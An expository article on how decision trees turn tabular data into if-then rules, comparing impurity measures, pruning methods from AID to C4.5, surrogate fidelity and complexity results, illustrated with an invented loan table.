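# Decision-tree rules as explanations of tabular classifiers, and the trade-off between purity and the number of splits

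## How a decision tree turns a table into regions and rules

A decision tree is a model that classifies records by putting each one through a series of simple tests, such as whether a borrower's income is at most 20,000. The tests a record goes through and the class it ends up in form an if-then rule, such as "if income is at most 20,000 and debt is high, predict default." Researchers have grown decision trees from data since 1963. People use the rules to describe data, make decisions, and describe how less readable models behave. The rules appeal mainly because anyone can check a short one against a record by hand. However, a tree may need many tests to separate the classes cleanly.

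### From a table to a tree

Tabular data is arranged in rows and named columns. Each row is a record, such as one patient or one loan, and each column holds a feature, such as age or income. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a census, with one row per citizen. Another column holds the label, which is the record's actual class. A tabular classifier is any model that takes a record's features and returns a class, such as a tree, a neural network or a scoring formula on a card.

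The columns of a table rarely share a scale. A medical record in the lecture notes *Tree Predictors* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2026) has an age, a weight, a smoking status (yes, no or ex) and a type of therapy. A method that measures distances between patients needs a way to compare differences in age with differences in smoking status. A tree avoids this problem because it tests one column at a time. For a numerical column, only the side of the threshold on which each record falls matters, so replacing every weight with its logarithm changes the threshold but not the resulting groups.

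Records enter a tree at the root, its top node. The root and every other internal node hold a split, a test on one feature that divides the node's records in two. A leaf is an end point, where the tree predicts a class. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, grows a tree on simulated data to decide whether a bank should grant credit. At the root split, the tree refuses applicants who already have a loan with the bank. At the second split, it refuses remaining applicants whose balance is below 10,354.5. At the third, it grants credit to applicants older than 26.5 and refuses the others. The tree has three splits, four leaves and a depth of three, where depth is the largest number of splits on any path from the root to a leaf.

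Each leaf has a path rule, which joins all the tests from the root to that leaf with "and" and gives the class predicted there. Marton's tree has only one path rule for granting credit, which requires no existing loan, a balance of at least 10,354.5, and an age above 26.5. Three path rules end in refusal, so a full description of when the tree refuses has to join them with "or". Cesa-Bianchi points out that any two-class tree can be translated into a logical formula in this way.

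Each leaf also has a region, the set of all possible records that would reach it, collected or not. When every split tests a single feature, the region is a box defined by a range for each feature, often open at one end. Marton contrasts such splits with oblique ones, which test a weighted sum of several features. Oblique splits cut the space at a slant and can separate the classes with fewer nodes, but a condition on 0.3 times age plus 0.7 times blood pressure is hard to read, so people who intend to use the rules usually choose single-feature splits.

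The regions cover every possible record without overlapping, so exactly one path rule applies to each record. If R₁ to R_L are the regions and c₁ to c_L are the classes at their leaves, the tree predicts class cᵢ for any record x in region Rᵢ. In other kinds of rule list, as Guidotti and colleagues note, several rules may cover the same record, and the model then needs a voting scheme to settle conflicts. A tree has one rule per leaf, and no rule has more conditions than the tree's depth.

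A path rule records every condition on the route to a leaf, so it is not always the shortest description of that leaf. *Decision Trees*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, shows a tree for three species of iris. Its first split is at a petal width of 0.80 cm and its second at 1.75 cm. The path rule for the third species reads "petal width above 0.80 and petal width above 1.75", where the second condition makes the first redundant.

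### Purity, support and impurity

In a tree trained on labelled records, each leaf predicts the most common class among the records that reach it. The purity of the leaf's region is the share of its records in that class. Its support is the number or share of records in the region.

In an invented table of 1,000 loans, 300 ended in default. Before any split, the tree is a single leaf that predicts repayment for every loan. Its support is all 1,000 loans, its purity is 70%, and it makes 300 errors.

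To choose splits, an algorithm needs a measure of impurity, a number that is zero when a region holds one class and largest when the classes are evenly mixed. Three common measures are defined using p, the share of each class in the region.

- Gini impurity is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. It equals the chance that two records, drawn at random with replacement, belong to different classes. For the whole loan table it is 1 − (0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.42.
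- Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, the sum running over the classes. For the loan table it is 0.881, on a scale that reaches 1 for an even mix of two classes.
- Misclassification error is 1 minus the largest share, or 1 minus the purity: here 0.30.

The score of a split is the average impurity of the resulting groups, weighted by each group's share of the records. Suppose a split on a column that marks borrowers with high debt produces one group of 300 loans with 200 defaults and another of 700 loans with 100 defaults.

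| Group | Loans | Defaults | Prediction | Purity | Gini | Entropy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All loans, before the split | 1,000 | 300 | repayment | 70% | 0.420 | 0.881 | 300 |
| High debt | 300 | 200 | default | 67% | 0.444 | 0.918 | 100 |
| No high debt | 700 | 100 | repayment | 86% | 0.245 | 0.592 | 100 |
| Both leaves, weighted | 1,000 | 300 | | 80% | 0.305 | 0.690 | 200 |

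The split reduces the weighted Gini impurity from 0.42 to about 0.305 (0.3 × 0.444 + 0.7 × 0.245) and the number of errors from 300 to 200. The tree now has two path rules. The first predicts default if debt is high (support 300 loans, purity 67%), and the second predicts repayment if debt is not high (support 700 loans, purity 86%).

The high-debt leaf is slightly less pure than the whole table: 67% of its loans defaulted, while 70% of all loans were repaid. This can happen because only the weighted average purity across leaves has to improve. A leaf's purity should therefore be compared with how common its majority class is in the whole table. Here that class is default, and the leaf's default rate is more than double the 30% rate in the whole table.

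Cesa-Bianchi proves that no split can raise the number of errors on the training records. The share of defaults in a node is the weighted average of the shares in its two children; here, 0.3 = 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 1/7. Misclassification error is a concave function of that share, so a straight line between two points on its curve never rises above the curve. The weighted average of the children's errors lies on the line between their two points, so it cannot exceed the parent's error, which lies on the curve at the same share of defaults. Gini impurity and entropy are also concave, so a split cannot raise their weighted averages above the parent's value either.

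Choosing splits by counting errors can miss useful ones. Cesa-Bianchi gives the example of a leaf with 80% positive records that splits into equal halves, one 60% positive and the other entirely positive. The tree still predicts "positive" for both halves, so the error stays at 0.2 even though the split has isolated a pure group. The Gini impurity, however, falls from 0.32 to 0.24. Plotted against the share of positive records, misclassification error forms two straight lines that meet at one half, so it doesn't fall when both children keep the parent's majority class. Gini impurity and entropy are curved everywhere, so they fall whenever the children's shares differ.

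The choice between Gini and entropy is less clear. *Classic machine learning methods* (2023) concludes from entropy's larger values that it penalizes mixed groups more heavily. But larger values alone don't change which split is chosen, since doubling every Gini value would leave the choice the same. Entropy does rise more steeply when a few examples of another class enter a pure leaf, so it favors completely pure leaves more strongly.

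### What a rule can be a claim about

"If debt is high, default" can serve as three different claims, and the evidence for each is different.

A rule can be a claim about the data, in which case it summarises a count: 200 of the 300 high-debt loans in the table defaulted. How reliably it predicts next year's loans is a separate question that depends a good deal on its support. A leaf with three loans, all defaults, has a purity of 100%. But three loans picked at random from the table would all be defaults about 3% of the time, and an algorithm that tries hundreds of splits will find some groups like this by chance. This is why the scikit-learn guide warns of overfitting, where a tree fits its training records but fails on new ones. The usual check is to measure purity again on records that weren't used to grow the tree.

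The rule can also describe how the tree itself decides, and then it is exact. The tree predicts default for every high-debt loan, including the 100 that borrowers repaid and any future loans. Repayments can't make this description false, because it is only about the tree's predictions.

Finally, someone may use the rule to explain another model's decisions. Suppose the bank scores its loans with a neural network. An analyst can train a tree, called a surrogate, on the network's predictions instead of the true labels, and present its rules as a description of the network. The rule is then a hypothesis that the network's predictions may contradict. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) point out in *REASONX* that the number at the leaf also changes meaning. In a tree trained on repayment records, 67% at the high-debt leaf is the share of borrowers who defaulted. In a surrogate, 67% is the share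 of high-debt loans for which the network predicts default, and the actual default rate could be anything.

Accuracy is the share of records on which a model's prediction matches the true label. Fidelity is the share on which a surrogate gives the same answer as the model it imitates. The loan tree has an accuracy of 80%. If it agrees with the bank's network on 950 of the 1,000 loans, its fidelity is 95%. With only two classes, either the tree or the network must be right on each of the 50 loans where they differ. At the same fidelity, the network's accuracy could therefore range from 75%, if it is wrong on all 50, to 85%, if it is right on all 50.

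A tree and a network can be equally accurate and still disagree on many loans. If a second network also scored 80% but made its 200 errors on loans the tree got right, the two would disagree on 400 loans and fidelity would be 60%. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) looks for simple stand-ins for large pretrained networks and requires each one to come within three percentage points of the network's accuracy. To guard against such disagreement, it also requires the stand-in's predictions to match the network's record by record, with a score of at least 0.8 after a correction for chance agreement.

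The gap also appears in real data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model to the network's output. This test used regression and linear models rather than classification and trees, so the scores are R², the share of variation that a model accounts for. The linear surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's output but only 0.67 against the actual costs, where the network scored 0.87. An ordinary linear model fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78, so it gave a better simple account of them than the surrogate did.

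Even if a surrogate matches the model on every record in a table, it may disagree with the model on other inputs. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes measured fidelity from the much stronger requirement that the surrogate and the model agree on every possible input in the domain of interest.

None of the three claims is about causes. The high-debt rule does not imply that paying down debt makes a borrower safer. Some borrowers may have run up debt because they lost their jobs, and the lost income would then explain both the debt and the default. Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022) discuss the general problem that interpretation methods describe models, while scientists care about models only as a way to learn about the world.

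In the standard cautionary example, researchers fitted a rule-based model to hospital records of pneumonia patients and found a rule that those with asthma had a lower risk, as *Ten Quick Tips for Deep Learning in Biology* (2021) recounts. The records supported the rule because hospitals gave asthma patients more aggressive care. According to *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), a hospital that used such a model without reading it would have given asthma patients lower priority for admission. The episode is therefore an argument for readable models, though a limited one. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) objects to the remedy, which was to edit the asthma term by hand. It argues that the model predicted deaths under usual care, while its users wanted to know what would happen if they sent a patient home. This seems the better diagnosis, because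 reading the rule exposed the problem, but deleting it would not produce an estimate of how asthma patients fare at home.

### More splits, more rules

Purer leaves help whichever claim a rule has to support, and getting them takes more splits. Each split replaces one leaf with two, so one rule becomes two, each with one more condition and a share of the old rule's records. A split never increases weighted impurity on the training records, so those records alone give no reason to stop. Practitioners therefore either limit growth or prune, cutting branches back afterwards. A tree of depth D with two-way splits has at most 2 to the power D leaves, and according to scikit-learn's guide, the number of records needed to fill the tree doubles with each level. If the 1,000 loans were spread evenly across a full tree, each leaf would hold about 31 at depth five and, on average, fewer than one at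 depth ten. However, the number of rules and their length need not grow together. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*, observe that a tree can have many leaves at the end of short paths, or few leaves and some paths too long for anyone to inspect in practice. Marton's credit tree, for example, takes three levels to reach four leaves, while a balanced tree would need two.

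## Growing trees for purity and pruning them for size, 1963 to 1993

Early tree-growing programs kept trees small by refusing splits that gained too little. Later ones grew a large tree, then cut it back. Five methods show this change: AID (1963), CHAID (1980), CART (1984), ID3 (1986) and C4.5 (1993). All five are greedy, meaning they take the best immediate split at each node and never revise it.

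| Method | Score for a split | Branches per split | Control of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AID | drop in squared distance from the group mean | two | stops when the drop is too small |
| CHAID | significance in a chi-squared test | two or more | stops when no split is significant |
| CART | drop in Gini impurity | two | grows a large tree, then prunes with cross-validation |
| ID3 | drop in entropy | one per value | stops when pure, or when a chi-squared test finds no relevant feature |
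| C4.5 | drop in entropy, divided by the entropy of the branch sizes | one per value, or two for a number | grows a large tree, then prunes with a pessimistic error estimate |

### Greedy growth, from AID to CHAID

James Morgan and John Sonquist developed AID, short for Automatic Interaction Detection, to analyse surveys. An interaction is a case where the effect of one feature depends on another, as when a degree raises older workers' earnings more than younger workers'. Sonquist, Baker and Morgan (1973), in *Searching for Structure*, describe the program as a simulation of what researchers had done with data for years, except that it followed a strategy fixed in advance, so others could reproduce the result. The same steps, with impurity as the score, grow a classification tree:

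1. Put all the records in one node, the root.
2. List every possible split of the node. A numerical feature with n distinct values offers n − 1 thresholds. A categorical feature with m values offers 2 to the power (m − 1), minus 1, ways to form two groups.
3. Score each split by the node's impurity minus the weighted average impurity of its children.
4. Make the split with the largest drop.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 in each child until the node is pure or a stopping rule applies.
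6. Give each leaf the most common class among its records.

AID predicted numbers such as earnings. Each leaf predicted its group's mean, and a group's impurity was the sum of squared distances from that mean. AID stopped splitting a node when the best split reduced impurity by less than a preset fraction of the root's impurity, as Loh (2014) recounts in *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees*. THAID, a 1972 version for predicting classes, chose the split that left the most records in the majority class of their group, which is also the split with the fewest errors.

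Statisticians had doubts about both programs. Loh cites a 1972 simulation in which AID severely overfitted its data. Loh also cites a 1973 objection that if two features are closely correlated, the tree may use only one of them, and someone who reads the tree as an explanation may wrongly conclude that the other is irrelevant.

AID's developers later acknowledged the overfitting. In *History and Future of Binary Segmentation Programs*, Morgan, Solenberger and Nagara call the first splits "extremely reliable" but warn that the last few may be idiosyncratic unless the user holds back a sample to test them. Their worked example divides 5,235 family heads by hourly earnings. The first split separates college graduates, who average $19.48, from the rest, who average $10.81. The last two of the nine splits divide certain married graduates in their thirties by whether they had left the state they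 grew up in ($25.30 against $16.86, with fewer than 200 people in each group) and certain men without a degree by whether they lived near a city. From these two splits, they advise graduates to move to another state and everyone else to live in or near a large city. This advice relies on the late splits they warn about, and it treats a difference between groups as the effect of moving.

Kass (1980), in *An Exploratory Technique for Investigating Large Quantities of Categorical Data*, adapted AID to categorical outcomes and replaced the preset fraction with a significance test. The resulting method, CHAID, first gives each category its own branch, or cuts a numerical feature into ten intervals. It then merges branches whose class shares do not differ significantly. For each feature, it computes a p-value, the probability of a difference in class shares at least as large as the one observed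 if the feature and the class were unrelated. It splits on the feature with the smallest p-value, or stops if none is small enough.

A program that tries hundreds of groupings will find small p-values by luck. CHAID therefore applies a Bonferroni adjustment, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons involved. Current software mostly uses a 1991 extension of Kass's method. *CHAID and Earlier Supervised Tree Methods* (Ritschard, 2011) explains how the extension differs from the original.

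### Why growers score impurity instead of errors

The loan example shows a weakness in THAID's rule of counting errors. The first split separated 300 high-debt loans, 200 of which defaulted, from 700 others, 100 of which defaulted, and the tree made 200 errors. Suppose split 2 divides the high-debt loans by income, and split 3 divides the other loans by how long the borrower has held their current job.

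| Leaf | Loans | Defaults | Prediction | Purity | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt, income at most 20,000 | 180 | 160 | default | 89% | 20 |
| High debt, income above 20,000 | 120 | 40 | repayment | 67% | 40 |
| No high debt, under a year in the job | 100 | 40 | repayment | 60% | 40 |
| No high debt, a year or more in the job | 600 | 60 | repayment | 90% | 60 |
| Whole tree | 1,000 | 300 | | 84% | 160 |

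Split 2 cuts the errors from 200 to 160, because the tree now predicts repayment for 120 loans of which 80 were repaid. Split 3 leaves the count unchanged, because both new leaves still predict repayment. The 700 loans it divides had 100 errors before the split and still have 100 after it, 40 in one leaf and 60 in the other. But the weighted Gini impurity of the whole tree falls by about 0.015.

The difference comes from the shapes of the two curves. Gini is strictly concave, meaning it curves everywhere, while error is straight on either side of one half. The node of 700 loans has a default share of 14.3%, and its two children have shares of 10% and 40%. On a graph of impurity against default share, the drop in impurity is the gap, at the parent's share, between the curve and the straight line joining the children's points. For Gini, the curve is at 0.245 and the line is at 0.223. Multiplying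 the gap of 0.022 by the 70% of loans in this node gives the 0.015. For error, all three points lie on one straight line, so the gap is zero.

If every available split leaves the majority classes unchanged, as split 3 does, an algorithm that counts errors has no basis for choosing between them.

Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, measured the effect on 180 data sets, using greedy trees of depth four at most. Trees grown on Gini were 1.2% more accurate on new records than trees grown by counting errors, which tended to stop growing early because no split seemed to help. They also found a drawback of strict concavity, which is that Gini can reward a split that doesn't reduce errors. For example, suppose a leaf has six records of one class and two of the other. Splitting it into a leaf with four records of the first class and a leaf with two of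 each lowers the weighted impurity from 0.375 to 0.25. There are still two errors, and half the records are now in a leaf whose prediction is no better than a coin toss. Counting errors worked better for programs that search over whole trees, which became practical much later, so the preference for Gini comes from growing trees one split at a time.

Split 3 is clutter if the rules are meant to describe the tree's predictions. "No high debt" already guarantees a prediction of repayment, and the split replaces that rule with two longer ones that give the same answer. The split is informative if the rules are meant to describe the loans themselves, because borrowers in new jobs defaulted four times as often as the others. Morgan and colleagues favor keeping this kind of detail. They argue that a good doctor wants to know which other diseases remain likely as well as the most probable one. In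 *Induction of Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1986) considered labelling each mixed leaf with its class share but chose the majority class because that gave fewer errors.

For the bank, the answer depends on what its errors cost. If a default costs c times as much as turning away a good borrower, refusing a whole group is cheaper than lending to it once its share of defaults exceeds 1/(1 + c). The 40% leaf exceeds that threshold when c is above 1.5, and the 10% leaf when c is above 9. Between those values, it is cheaper to refuse applicants in the 40% leaf and lend to those in the 10% leaf, so the split affects who gets a loan even though it changed no predictions under equal costs.

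### Features with many values

Quinlan wrote ID3 to predict from features of a chess board whether the side with a knight would lose to the side with a rook within a fixed number of moves. ID3 splits on the feature with the highest information gain, which is the entropy before the split minus the weighted entropy after it, and gives each value of that feature its own branch. In Quinlan's example, nine of 14 Saturday mornings suit an unspecified activity. The information gain is 0.246 bits for outlook (sunny, overcast or rain), 0.151 for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature, so the tree splits on outlook first.

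Information gain is biased toward features with many values. In a medical task, it favored the patient's age, recorded in nine ranges, over features that specialists thought more relevant. Quinlan notes that dividing one value of a feature into two can never lower its gain, even if the division is arbitrary. If the loan table had a column of unique account numbers, a split on it would give 1,000 pure leaves with one loan each. Its gain would be the full 0.881 bits, compared with 0.192 for high debt, even though account numbers would be useless for classifying next year's loans.

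Quinlan's remedy, which C4.5 later adopted, was the gain ratio. It divides a feature's gain by the entropy of the branch sizes, −Σ s log₂ s, where s is the share of records in each branch. A thousand equal branches have an entropy of log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, so the account number scores 0.881/9.97 = 0.088. High debt splits the loans 30% to 70%, which gives an entropy of 0.881 bits, so it scores 0.192/0.881 = 0.217 and is chosen over the account number.

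A feature that sends nearly all records down one branch gives the ratio a tiny denominator, so it can score well even when its gain is small. Quinlan therefore considers only features whose gain is at least average. In a table with few columns, this rule can exclude a useful feature. If account number and high debt were the only two columns, the average gain would be 0.54 and high debt would not qualify. Adding four columns with almost no gain would lower the average to 0.18, and high debt would then qualify.

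A rival program of the time, ASSISTANT, avoided many-way splits by sorting a feature's values into two groups. Its developers reported smaller and more accurate trees, but people found them harder to understand, since a branch might group unrelated values and a path might test the same feature several times. Searching for the best grouping also takes a lot of computation, because a feature with 20 values can be divided into two groups in 524,287 ways.

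Two-way splits still favor features with many values. A feature with ten categories can be split in two in 511 ways, and a yes-or-no feature in only one, so the first has far more chances to look useful by luck. Quinlan thought two-way splits removed this bias, but Loh disagrees. AID, CART and C4.5 all have it. If the feature at the top of a tree also had the most possible splits, it may not be the most important one.

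### Why early stopping fails

Some limit on growth is necessary because real records contain errors, and fitting even one error can make a tree larger. Quinlan's tree for the 14 Saturday mornings has eight nodes, including leaves. He shows that if one morning has the wrong class, the smallest tree that fits every record has twelve.

He first tried requiring a minimum gain, much as AID had done, but a threshold high enough to exclude irrelevant features also excluded relevant ones. He then used a chi-squared test, which compares the class counts in each branch with the counts expected if the feature were irrelevant. ID3 splits on a feature only if the test rejects irrelevance with high confidence, such as 99%. For a two-way split with two classes, 99% confidence requires a statistic above 6.6. Split 3 in the loan tree has a statistic of 63, so ID3 would keep it.

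But every rule that evaluates one split at a time fails on exclusive-or, a pattern in which a record is positive only when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is true. For example, a dataset might have 400 records, with 100 for each combination of features A and B.

| | B true | B false |
|---|---|---|
| A true | 100 negative | 100 positive |
| A false | 100 positive | 100 negative |

At the root, half the records are positive and the Gini impurity is 0.5. After a split on A, half the records in each branch are still positive, so the impurity stays at 0.5 and the information gain and chi-squared statistic are both zero. The same is true of a split on B. AID, CHAID and ID3 would all stop here with 200 errors. But a tree that splits on A anyway, and then on B in each branch, has four pure leaves and makes no errors.

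CART, by Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone, avoids the problem by growing a tree until the leaves are very small or pure, and only then deciding which branches to keep. This allows it to evaluate each split together with everything below it.

Growing the tree before pruning it does not fully solve exclusive-or, though. At the root, A and B both score zero, while an irrelevant feature will usually score slightly above zero by chance, so a greedy algorithm will tend to split on that feature first. It may find A and B further down, in a larger tree than necessary, or it may run out of records before then. Looking ahead several splits would help. Concept Learning System, a 1966 ancestor of ID3, did this, but it took considerable computation, and ID3 omitted it for speed.

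Morgan and colleagues added a look-ahead option to AID's successor to search for effects that cancel out in this way, but dropped it because they never found any. One group's experience with survey data is limited evidence, but it suggests that perfect cancellation is rare in practice. Stopping early is still risky, because a weak split can make a strong one possible below it.

### Pruning at a price per leaf

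CART's pruning puts a price on leaves. If R is the tree's error rate on the training records and L is its number of leaves, the cost of the tree is

R + αL

where α is the price of one leaf. At α = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth having only if it removes more than ten errors per thousand records. For each α, CART looks for the cheapest tree it can get by cutting branches off the large one, and it takes the smallest if several tie.

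The loan tree with all three splits has four leaves and makes 160 errors, so its penalized error is 0.16 + 4α. Without split 3, it has three leaves and makes the same number of errors, so its penalized error is 0.16 + 3α. The two are equal at α = 0, and the smaller tree's is lower at any positive α, so pruning removes split 3 at α = 0.

Removing split 2 as well leaves a tree with two leaves and 200 errors, whose penalized error is 0.20 + 2α. This equals the three-leaf tree's 0.16 + 3α when α = 0.04, so pruning removes split 2 at that value. A single leaf makes 300 errors and has a penalized error of 0.30 + α, which equals 0.20 + 2α when α = 0.10. At that value pruning removes the last split, and the tree predicts repayment for everyone.

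| Splits kept | Leaves | Error rate | Cheapest when α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 0.16 | never alone |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.16 | 0 to 0.04 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| none | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 or more |

In a larger tree, CART finds this sequence by weakest-link pruning. For each internal node, it computes how much the error rate would rise if the node became a leaf, and divides that by the number of leaves removed. It turns the node with the lowest result into a leaf, then repeats the process. In the exclusive-or tree, turning the root into a leaf would raise the error rate by 0.5 and remove three leaves, or 0.167 per leaf. CART therefore keeps the whole tree until α reaches 0.167, even though the first split does not reduce the error by itself.

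So CART discards split 3 because it corrects no predictions, while ID3's test would keep it because job tenure is clearly related to default. The result also depends on what R measures. When scikit-learn prunes a tree, it uses weighted impurity instead of the error rate, and it would keep split 3 until α reached 0.015. If job tenure is missing from a pruned tree, it may still be related to default.

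Errors on the training records can't be used to choose α, because α = 0 always gives the fewest. In the 1970s Breiman and Stone had the idea of using cross-validation instead. CART divides the loans at random into ten parts of 100. It sets one part aside, grows a tree on the other 900, prunes it at each candidate α, and counts the errors on the 100. After doing this for all ten parts, it has an error count for each α over all 1,000 loans, and every prediction comes from a tree grown without that loan. CART then prunes the original tree at the α with the fewest errors. The ten trees may have different splits, so a branch in one may not exist in the others, but α is the penalty per leaf in all of them.

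The final tree can be very small. AMS's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* describes a study at a San Diego hospital that recorded 19 variables for 215 heart attack patients to identify those likely to die within 30 days. The tree that Breiman and colleagues obtained classifies each patient using at most three questions, about blood pressure, age and heart rhythm.

### Pessimistic pruning and shorter rules in C4.5

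C4.5 doesn't grow the many trees that cross-validation requires. It grows one and prunes it using only the training records, assuming that each leaf will have a higher error rate on new records than on those. For a leaf with N records and E errors, it takes the upper end of a confidence interval for the error rate, with a default confidence setting of 25%, and multiplies it by N to estimate the number of errors. C4.5 replaces a node's branches with a single leaf if the estimate for that leaf is no higher than the sum of the estimates for the leaves it replaces.

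C4.5 estimates about 107 errors if the 700 loans without high debt form one leaf. Split 3 divides them into groups of 100 and 600, with estimates of about 44 and 66 errors, or 110 in total, so C4.5 removes the split. It keeps split 2, which lowers the estimate for the high-debt loans from about 106 to 68. The method raises the estimated error rate most for small leaves. A pure leaf of six records gets an expected error rate of 21%, compared with 0.2% for a pure leaf of 600.

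Loh describes the formula as heuristic. It is hard to justify statistically because a confidence interval assumes a random sample, and the algorithm chose these leaves because they had few errors. In 1989, *An Empirical Comparison of Pruning Methods for Decision Tree Induction* tested five methods in several domains and found that three performed well, including cost-complexity pruning and a method that prunes with separate records. The other two, including an earlier version of pessimistic pruning, could cause problems.

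C4.5 also tends to leave large trees. Loh reports a comparison of 33 classification algorithms in which C4.5's trees had, on average, about twice as many leaves as those of QUEST, which selects features by significance tests. *Improving the precision of classification trees* (2010) shows a C4.5 tree that, even after pruning, splits repeatedly on one variable near the bottom, a possible sign of overfitting.

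Quinlan observes in *Simplifying Decision Trees* that accurate trees are often so complex that experts cannot understand them. His 1986 paper describes a chess tree that was opaque until Alen Shapiro rebuilt it as nine small trees, each of which made sense to an expert. Shapiro had people define the intermediate concepts, so the clarity came partly from human knowledge that was not in the table.

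As an automatic alternative, C4.5 can turn the tree into a list of rules and shorten each one separately. It starts with the path rules of the unpruned tree. For each condition in a rule, it computes the pessimistic error rate with that condition removed. It drops the condition whose removal gives the lowest rate, as long as that rate is no higher than before, and repeats until every removal would raise the rate.

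The rule "if debt is not high and the borrower has been in the job under a year, predict repayment" covers 100 loans with 40 errors, for a pessimistic error rate of 44%. Without the job condition, the rule covers 700 loans with 100 errors and the rate falls to 15%, so C4.5 drops the condition. The corresponding rule for borrowers with a year or more in the job has a rate of 11%. Dropping its job condition would raise the rate to 15%, so C4.5 keeps it.

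The rules are shorter, but they now overlap. A low-debt borrower with a steady job satisfies both. C4.5 therefore puts the rules in order and adds a default class for records that none of them covers. To understand why a record got its prediction, a reader may have to check that no earlier rule applied, which offsets some of the benefit of shorter rules.

### How depth uses up the records

Pruning matters more as a tree gets deeper, because each leaf holds fewer records. At depth ten, a balanced tree has only about one of the 1,000 loans per leaf, and a leaf with one record is always pure. Quinlan describes this as the worst case of his own method, where growth ends in single-record groups that meet the condition for a leaf. Training purity at that depth would be 100% even if the classes were random.

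The figures become unreliable well before then. Suppose that 30% of borrowers default and no feature is related to default. With 31 loans per leaf, as at depth five, the leaves' default rates would range from about 14% to 46% by chance alone. With four per leaf, as at depth eight, about a quarter of the leaves would be completely pure. These estimates assume random splits. A greedy algorithm searches for pure leaves, so it would produce more of them.

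Held-out records correct for this when measuring the accuracy of the whole tree, but they help much less with a single rule. If the bank sets aside 300 loans for testing, a balanced tree of depth five sends about nine of them to each of its 32 leaves. A default rate measured on nine loans has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the bank would still have little idea how pure any one leaf is.

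## How many splits purity can cost: proofs from 1976 onward

Every extra level of a tree leaves fewer records in each leaf, so the number of splits needed for a clean separation matters. That number depends on the size of the smallest adequate tree and on how much larger the tree becomes when an algorithm must build it one split at a time.

### Why the smallest tree is hard to find

In *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete*, Hyafil and Rivest (1976) studied how to find, given a set of objects and a list of yes-or-no tests, the tree that identifies every object with the fewest tests on average. Each such tree has one leaf per object, so the trees differ only in the depth of their leaves. Hyafil and Rivest proved that this problem is NP-hard, even when each test picks out at most three objects. An algorithm that always solved an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in the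 size of the input would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists.

In classification, several records of one class can share a leaf, so the number of leaves varies too. Later proofs showed that finding the tree with the fewest leaves that fits a labelled table is also hard, as is finding a tree close to that size. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Koch and colleagues that it is NP-hard to get within any constant factor of the smallest tree's size. This holds even for an algorithm that can request the label of any record, including records not in the table.

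These are worst-case results, and finding the most accurate small tree is still practical. With 20 yes-or-no features, an algorithm can find the most accurate tree of depth three by trying 20 features at the root, 19 in each of the two branches, and 18 in each branch below those. It can search the two sides of a split separately, so it needs only 20 × 2 × 19 × 2 × 18 = 27,360 evaluations at the last level. At depth ten, the same method needs about 3.4 × 10¹⁴.

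Accepting a few errors also makes the problem easier. Mehta and Raghavan showed in 2002 how to find a tree that approximates a yes-or-no function as closely as desired and has no more leaves than the smallest exact tree. Their method takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential.

NP-hardness concerns the time needed to find the smallest tree, not how many leaves that tree has, so even a tree with few leaves can be hard to find.

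### How fast greedy splits reduce errors

Kearns and Mansour (1996), in *On the Boosting Ability of Top-Down Decision Tree Learning Algorithms*, studied how many splits a greedy tree needs to bring its error rate below a target ε. There is no general answer, since the features might be unrelated to the class. They therefore made a weak hypothesis assumption that, however the records are weighted, some available test predicts the class with an error of at most 1/2 − γ, where γ is the test's minimum advantage over random guessing.

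The proof uses this assumption only at the tree's nodes, with examples weighted so that both classes have the same total weight. Without this weighting, a node where 90% of borrowers repay would satisfy the assumption trivially, because the rule "always predict repayment" is right 90% of the time even though it doesn't split the node.

In the loan table, high debt marks 200 of the 300 borrowers who defaulted and 100 of the 700 who repaid. As a test for default, it misses a third of the defaulters and wrongly flags a seventh of those who repaid. With the two classes weighted equally, the error is the average of these rates, 24%, so the advantage is 0.26. The split on income has an advantage of 0.30, and the split on job tenure has an advantage of 0.15 even though it corrected no predictions.

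Kearns and Mansour treat the tree's total weighted impurity as a quantity that each split must reduce. They rescale impurity so that an even mix scores 1, which turns Gini impurity into 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of one class in the node. On this scale a tree's impurity is never lower than its error rate, so an impurity below ε guarantees an error below ε. For Gini, the proof goes as follows:

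1. A test with advantage γ must produce two children that differ. Suppose a share τ of the node's records goes to one child, and the children's values of q differ by δ. Then τ(1 − τ)δ is at least γq(1 − q), which rules out a very lopsided split or two nearly identical children.
2. Because the impurity curve is concave, children that differ have a lower average impurity than their parent. For Gini the drop is exactly 4τ(1 − τ)δ². Combined with step 1, this makes the drop at least 16γ²q²(1 − q)².
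3. If the error is still above ε after t splits, some leaf must be both fairly large and fairly mixed. It holds at least ε/(2t) of the records, and its minority class makes up at least ε/2 of them. The greedy algorithm chooses the best split in the whole tree, so its next split lowers the total by at least as much as the best split of this leaf.
4. The guaranteed drop is therefore proportional to 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t grows only as fast as the logarithm of t, so t may have to be exponentially large before the drops add up to enough.

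At the root of the loan tree, step 2 guarantees a drop of 0.048. The actual drop is 0.23, almost five times as much.

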